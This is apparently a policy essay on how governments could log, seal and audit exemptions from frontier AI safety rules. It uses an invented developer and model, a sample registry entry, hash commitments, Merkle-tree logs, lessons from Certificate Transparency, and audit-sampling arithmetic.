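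Under SB 53, a developer's report on a new model must describe "generally applicable" restrictions on its use, but it need not describe exceptions for chosen customers, because those are not generally applicable. The law also does not require a report when a developer shares a model with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it.

The US government is also a privileged user. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary process for developers to give national security agencies early access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government cannot use this process to approve or block a launch. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework behind the order. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*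 (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell what developers agree to when they join, or whether the government has agreed to shorter reviews for some companies.

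## How exemptions for frontier AI could be logged and checked

No government keeps an exemption registry for frontier AI. Regulators, election auditors and browser makers already use some of the parts such a registry would need, but other parts exist only in research papers.

### One entry for a delayed test

Suppose a state law requires an independent evaluator to test every new frontier model before release, but lets a state safety office grant exemptions. Brask, the invented AI developer, wants to replace its model Heron 3 because users have found a way around its safeguards against cyberattacks. Heron 4 fixes this problem, but the evaluator has no free staff for eight weeks. Brask asks to release Heron 4 immediately and finish the outside tests within 90 days.

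The table shows how the entry might look after the exemption has ended. The last column gives the access level for each item: public immediately, public after a delay, or sealed (open only to regulators and cleared auditors).

| Field | Entry for Brask | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Number and status | 2027-014, granted; request arrived February 8 | Public |
| Developer | Brask and its parent company | Public |
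| Model | Heron 4, exact version | Public from release |
| Rule lifted | Outside testing before release | Public |
| Reason | Heron 4 closes a gap in Heron 3; no evaluator free until early April | Summary public; details of the gap delayed |
| Substitute safeguard | Brask runs the tests itself while a government scientist watches | Summary public; list of missing outside tests delayed |
| Conditions | At most 300 business customers; incident reports within 72 hours; outside tests finished by May 30 | Public; customers' names sealed |
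| Approving official | The office's deputy director, by name | Public |
| Start and expiry | March 1 to May 30, 2027 | Public |
| Renewals | Office refused 30 more days on May 14 | Public |
| Incidents | On April 12 a customer got working attack code from the model; Brask reported it on April 17 | Date and type public; method sealed |
| Closing result | Outside tests finished on May 27; Brask broke the 72-hour condition | Public; full test report sealed |

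Developers update their models often, so the entry has to identify one exact version. Otherwise Brask could release a much stronger system under the name Heron 4 and claim the same exemption. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for a ledger of public participation in AI governance, requires strict versioning of models and datasets to avoid this kind of confusion.

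An exemption registry's incident field can use New York's reporting requirements. According to Morrison Foerster, a report of a critical safety incident there must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The registry should also name the exemption condition involved and state whether the developer broke it. The public file on Zoox's fire-scene incident lacks this information.

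The office should open an entry when it receives a request, not when it decides on one. If it numbers requests in order, a gap in the numbers will reveal a missing entry. Each entry would eventually record whether the request was granted, refused or withdrawn, and why.

Rivals could learn about an unannounced Brask model from an early entry. The office could therefore withhold the model's name until release, or for six months after a refusal or withdrawal, but still publish the developer, the rule and the dates. Rivals would still learn that Brask has something new to test, but they could assume that of any frontier developer.

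Exceptions that no official approves also need registry entries. A developer that relies on a conflicting federal contract, or skips outside evaluators because it judges a new model to be as safe as an old one, would file the same form and name the executive responsible.

### What to publish, delay or seal

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, will soon create several levels of access. Pozza and colleagues explain that large developers must publish their safety frameworks and send the state's new AI office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. From January 2028, the office must also report to the governor and legislature on safety incidents, using only anonymised and aggregated information. These levels apply to whole documents, but an exemption registry would need different levels within a single entry, because an entry can contain both harmless facts, such as an expiry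 date, and details that could help an attacker.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose a national registry of frontier models that would be much less open to the public. At first, only approved officials could read it, though anyone could check whether a developer had registered a particular model. They worry that publishing design details would help competitors and encourage a race, and that publishing test results could teach criminals how to misuse a model. They add that a private registry would be easier to set up because it would face less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies.

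Their caution makes sense for a database of how models work but is less convincing for exemptions, because an exemption changes what the law requires of one company, and most of its registry entry has nothing to do with the model's design. Avoiding scrutiny is also not an advantage for a record meant to reveal favouritism.

Trade secrets still need protection, so a rule could let a developer withhold a field if it specified the field, the harm it expects from disclosure and the date its claim ends. The developer could never withhold its name, the rule it is exempt from, the conditions, the official or the dates. The office would have 30 days to rule on a claim. If it missed that deadline, the field would become public when the exemption ended, unless a court extended the protection. This would be hard on a developer with a sound claim, but keeping the field secret by default would reward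 delay. EPA, for example, still withholds its analysis of each refinery because it has not ruled on the companies' claims.

Attackers might also use the registry to find missing safeguards. If the entry stated in March that nobody outside Brask had tested whether Heron 4 helps with cyberattacks, criminals might try that model first. The office could publish the general rule and the dates immediately, but withhold the specific gap until the safeguard is working again or 180 days have passed, whichever comes first. It could extend the delay only by adding a dated notice to the public entry. Readers would learn in March that Brask had skipped outside testing of Heron 4, and on May 27 they would learn which tests were missing.

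A delay gives limited protection, because anyone with access to Heron 4 can ask it for attack code. The office should therefore never grant an exemption that is safe only while it stays secret. If the office thinks naming the missing safeguard would be dangerous, it should probably demand a stronger substitute, such as a limit on the number of customers, before granting the exemption.

Exemptions for models that a company uses only internally are harder to sort, since no customer sees the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) offers a starting point. It divides information about internal deployment into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. Developers could use the results for public documents and for private reports to regulators.

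Officials in different states may need to see the same sealed file. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform financial regulators already have. An official in Illinois could then check whether Brask had given New York the same reasons for an exemption.

### A fingerprint for each sealed field

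When a sealed field is opened, readers need to know that the office has not changed the text since sealing it. A cryptographic commitment can show this. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) compares a commitment to a lockbox that keeps a message secret and unchangeable until someone opens it in front of others.

A simple version uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 256 bits. Changing one letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The office would take four steps:

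1. Write the sealed text, such as "no outside test for help with cyberattacks".
2. Add a long random number, called a salt.
3. Publish the fingerprint of the text and salt together.
4. When the delay ends, publish the text and the salt, so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare.

Without the salt, an attacker could list the dozen or so tests that might be missing, calculate a fingerprint for each, and see which one matched. *SOBA* (2011), a method for auditing elections, uses a salt so officials can commit to a ballot's identifier without revealing it.

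Each sealed field needs its own salt and fingerprint, so that the office can open one and keep the others closed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018), a proposal for nuclear arms control, shows how this might work. A country commits to basic facts about a weapons storage site, together with a fingerprint of more sensitive data that it may reveal only before an inspection. The commitment includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that the country made the commitment after receiving that number.

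*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) shows that opening fields in one update can reveal part of an earlier one. If a renewal for Brask stated that the same tests were still missing, opening that field would also reveal part of the original entry. The office should check what an opened field implies about the fields that remain closed.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

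These fingerprints would not reveal that the office had deleted a whole entry. Detecting deletions requires an append-only log, in which the office can add entries but cannot change or remove any unnoticed. The office would add corrections as new entries linked to the old ones. With such a log, Commerce Department officials could not have silently replaced their published reasons for tariff decisions.

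Suppose the log has four entries with the fingerprints h1, h2, h3 and h4. The office combines them in pairs, using the hash function H:

h12 = H(h1, h2)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

The office publishes the root every day. If someone later alters entry 2, then h2, h12 and the root all change, and the root no longer matches the one that auditors and journalists saved. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the office only has to supply h1 and h34. A reader who has entry 2 can use them to calculate the root. When entries 5 and 6 arrive, the new root is H(old root, h56). Anyone who saved the old root can use h56 to check that the first four entries are unchanged.

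This structure is a Merkle tree, and its proofs stay small even when the log is very large. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for the actions of AI agents, cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only three kilobytes. A registry with 40 exemptions hardly needs that efficiency, but people outside the office still need to save the root, because an office that controls every copy of it could rewrite the whole log.

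*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* suggests that an organisation keep its own signed log and periodically file proof of the log's contents with an outside service, without using a public blockchain. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) proposes putting the root on a blockchain and keeping the underlying records of AI development private. For a small exemption registry, printing the root in an official gazette would probably be enough.

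### What website certificates show about public logs

The working precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps protect web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the site's identity. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued hundreds of false certificates.

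*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes a way to expose certificates that website owners did not request. An authority or anyone else submits a certificate to a public log, which returns a signed receipt that commits the log's operator to adding it within a fixed time. Browsers reject certificates without a receipt. Website owners, or monitoring services they use, search the logs for certificates they did not request. The logs now take in billions of certificates a year, according to *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (Ayer, 2025). Ayer's company runs a monitoring service.

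Even an expert can overlook a bad entry in a public log for a long time. From February 2024 to August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina recorded the certificates in public logs, but Cloudflare missed them, even though it runs some of these logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates.

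Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) admits three failures. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, the system could not filter so many entries well enough, and Cloudflare had not switched on alerts for all its domains. When outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025, Cloudflare mishandled two reports before it responded to a message on a public mailing list. Fina, which issued the certificates, said it had done so by mistake during internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

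Cloudflare had a strong interest in finding these certificates, had software to search for them, and could easily check whether it had requested them. A reader of Brask's entry has to judge whether a substitute safeguard is good enough, which software can't do by comparing names. The case for exemption logs is therefore weaker than the success of Certificate Transparency might suggest.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their logs do not prevent or detect false certificates unless people read them. In an exemption log, a matching fingerprint would prove that the office had not changed a text, but the text may have been false from the start. An exemption that nobody logged would leave no fingerprint. The office could also show different versions of the log to different readers, who would find out only by comparing roots. If the office lost a salt or refused to open a field, nobody could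 recover the text from the fingerprint alone. An inspector general should therefore hold copies of every sealed text and salt from the first day.

A fingerprint of the model itself would also help. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains how a company can commit to a private model during an audit, so that it cannot later serve customers a different one. But in the workflow the paper describes, the company sees the audit data before it commits, so it could tune the model to that data. Brask should have to commit to Heron 4 before it sees the test questions.

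*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system for sealed court orders that authorise electronic surveillance. Judges post cryptographic commitments to their orders on a public ledger. Courts can then publish totals without pooling their case files, and prove chosen facts about an order without opening it. An AI safety office could use the same methods to prove that no sealed exemption lasts longer than 90 days. Frankle and colleagues report that the tools ran efficiently at the scale of the US federal judiciary, but the system was a proof of concept. According to MIT News, the team was still exploring whether to develop a prototype with particular judges.

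### Who would check the exemptions

Public comment works better for long exemptions than for short ones. A 30-day comment period would last a third as long as Brask's exemption, and customers would meanwhile keep using the flawed Heron 3. The office could take comments after granting an urgent exemption and require a comment period before any renewal.

Independent auditors with clearance would read the sealed fields and check the conditions, for example by counting Heron 4's customers. The office should choose the auditors even if developers pay for them, since an auditor that Brask can replace has a reason to be lenient. The auditors also need to be checked. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission license private AI regulators, then periodically audit and relicense them. The commission could do the same for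 auditors.

That proposal also has a drawback for an exemption registry, because certified developers would escape tort liability when other people misuse their models. Fewer victims could then sue, and lawsuits are one way evidence of a bad exemption might come out.

An inspector general should concentrate on the office that grants the exemptions, because finding exemptions that were never logged takes access to emails, calendars and staff. The Commerce Department's inspector general had such access when it uncovered poorly documented contacts about tariff exclusions. Legislators could use the yearly totals to see which rules the office lifts most often and decide whether to rewrite them. They should also get the number of sealed fields, so that they notice if secrecy becomes routine.

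Courts can cancel an exemption that fails its legal test, but Brask's exemption would almost certainly expire before a judgment, as Belgium's authorisations of treated seeds did. A law could let judges rule on expired exemptions too, so that the office could not use the same unlawful reasoning for the next developer.

New York is building some capacity to check AI developers. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, 2026, to enforce the duties in the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

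### How many exemptions to audit

Suppose the office has granted 40 exemptions and four of the holders are breaking their conditions. An auditor picks ten exemptions at random. The chance that the first one is sound is 36 in 40. If it is, the chance that the second is sound is 35 in 39, and so on. The chance of missing all four breaches is the product of ten such fractions:

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × … × 27/31 ≈ 0.30

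The auditor therefore finds at least one breach about 70% of the time, as long as the auditor recognises every breach in the sample.

| Exemptions audited, out of 40 | Chance of finding a breach if four holders break conditions | Chance if only one does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 13% |
| 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

The office has a 70% chance of learning that something is wrong. Brask cares more about the chance that the auditor picks its exemption, which is only 25%. In the deterrence model, if auditors recognise abuse 40% of the time and the loss is 100, the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.4 × 100, or 10. Abuse with a gain of 10 would then break even, so an audit of this size would deter it only if auditors became more skilled or penalties rose.

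Weak auditing also makes the 70% figure too optimistic. If auditors recognise only half of the breaches they examine, their chance of finding at least one falls to about 42%. A clean result would be weak evidence of compliance. Even if nine of the 40 holders were breaking their conditions, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 5% of the time.

Repeating the audit helps if the same developers keep breaking their conditions. Two separate yearly samples of ten would find at least one of the four about 91% of the time. But Brask's exemption lasts 90 days, so auditors would have to include expired exemptions, and developers would have to keep their records after expiry. The office should also audit any exemption under which a serious incident occurs.

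### Should an unlisted exemption count?

A registry will not keep exemptions from moving to unlogged channels if an official can grant the same relief in a private letter. The law could therefore make an exemption take effect only once it appears in the log. If Brask released Heron 4 because an official had approved it over the phone, Brask would be breaking the testing rule, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. This would help prevent secret exemptions because Brask, which most wants the exemption to be valid, would insist on a log entry.

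Browsers already apply this principle to certificates, and New York has a related rule for AI companies. From January 1, 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The state's AI office will publish a list of developers that have filed. It can charge a developer $1,000 for each day without a statement. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the rule covers. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation, according to Pozza and colleagues.

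McKernon and colleagues would also require businesses to verify that any frontier model they use is in the registry, or face fines, much as banks must verify who their customers are. A similar duty for exemptions would require a hospital to look up Heron 4's entry before buying access. The researchers suggest 6 to 12 months of public education before such a duty begins.

Strict rules can also punish honest mistakes. In December 2025, Ayer found that 16 certificate authorities had made logging errors, mostly by using logs that some browsers did not yet accept. Visitors to the affected websites could get a warning that their connection was not private. Brask could similarly lose a sound exemption because a clerk sent the entry to the wrong place. To prevent this, the law could let either the office or Brask submit the signed decision, and make the exemption valid as soon as the log returns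 a receipt.

Full entries are harder to complete in an emergency. Suppose attackers are shutting down hospital computers on a Saturday night, and an untested version of Heron could find the weakness they are using. Filling in a dozen fields might take hours. The office could instead log only the developer, the rule, the official and the time, which would take minutes. This short entry would make the exemption valid for 72 hours, after which it would lapse unless the full entry followed. The FDA already gives permission by telephone for emergency drug use and receives the paperwork later.

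Logging could still delay an emergency exemption if the log were offline or an official waited for the receipt. The law could let an inspector general record the decision if the log failed. It should also require an audit of every emergency exemption, or officials might start to describe ordinary requests as emergencies.

The rule could not prevent every hidden exemption. Certificate authorities may still issue unlogged certificates to customers who don't need browsers to accept them, and Cloudflare notes that most software for looking up internet addresses does not require logging. Similarly, if an office quietly declines to enforce the testing rule, there is no formal exemption for a court to declare void. Brask would still be breaking the law, but it would have little to fear unless someone outside the office could also take it to court. The rule on unlisted exemptions would therefore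 work best if at least two bodies could enforce the testing rule.

### Existing proposals for AI registries

Governments have registered AI systems for several years, mostly for other purposes. McKernon and colleagues trace the first significant registry to a 2019 order by New York City's mayor, which covered algorithms that city agencies used. Under its 2021 rules, China requires developers of certain algorithms to register and submit a self-assessment and basic details such as the provider's name. The researchers think these registries and the EU's collect too little information for governments to learn what frontier models can do.

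Their own registry would contain much more, including each model's size, training data, training compute and safety test results, as well as the developer's security standards. Developers would register each model before deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The government would run the registry because outsourcing can create conflicts of interest. The researchers cite the trouble that followed when the FAA let Boeing certify parts of its own work.

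*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify the government before training a frontier model, describe their security, share the results of safety tests and report large data centres. To encourage participation, access to the latest AI chips could depend on joining the scheme.

| Scheme | Status | What it records | Who can read it |
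|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statements | Law, in force from January 2027 | Large developers and their owners | Public list of developers that have filed |
| New York incident reports | Law, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | State officials; yearly aggregate report from 2028 |
| McKernon and colleagues | Proposal | Frontier models before deployment | Officials; public lookup of registered models |
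| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Proposal | Planned training runs, security, data centres and test results | Government |
| Charnock and colleagues | Proposal | Models in internal use | Public documents and private reports |
| *Right to History* | Proposal | Actions of AI agents | Holders of the log, with proofs for checking it |

None of these schemes focuses on exemptions. McKernon and colleagues left mandatory safety standards out of their registry because the science of testing AI was still immature, so developers would have few rules to seek exemptions from. An exemption registry makes sense only once a law imposes a specific duty, such as outside testing by a certain date.

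A model registry would still make an exemption registry more useful. If both registries used the same identifiers for models such as Heron 4, an official could compare the number of exemptions with the number of models and see whether exempted models had more incidents. New York's incident reports could supply part of the evidence. Developers there have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, and New York must also accept reports from the public. But because the yearly report will be anonymised, only officials could match an incident to an exemption.

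New York could probably start logging exemptions without a new statute. Section 1428 requires each disclosure statement to include whatever information the state's AI office requests, and the office can also write rules that add reporting or publication duties. The office could ask all large developers to list the exceptions they rely on, such as a conflicting federal contract or a federal standard followed in place of the state's. Developers must renew the statement every two years and whenever the information materially changes, so the office would also learn about new exceptions that arise within the two years.
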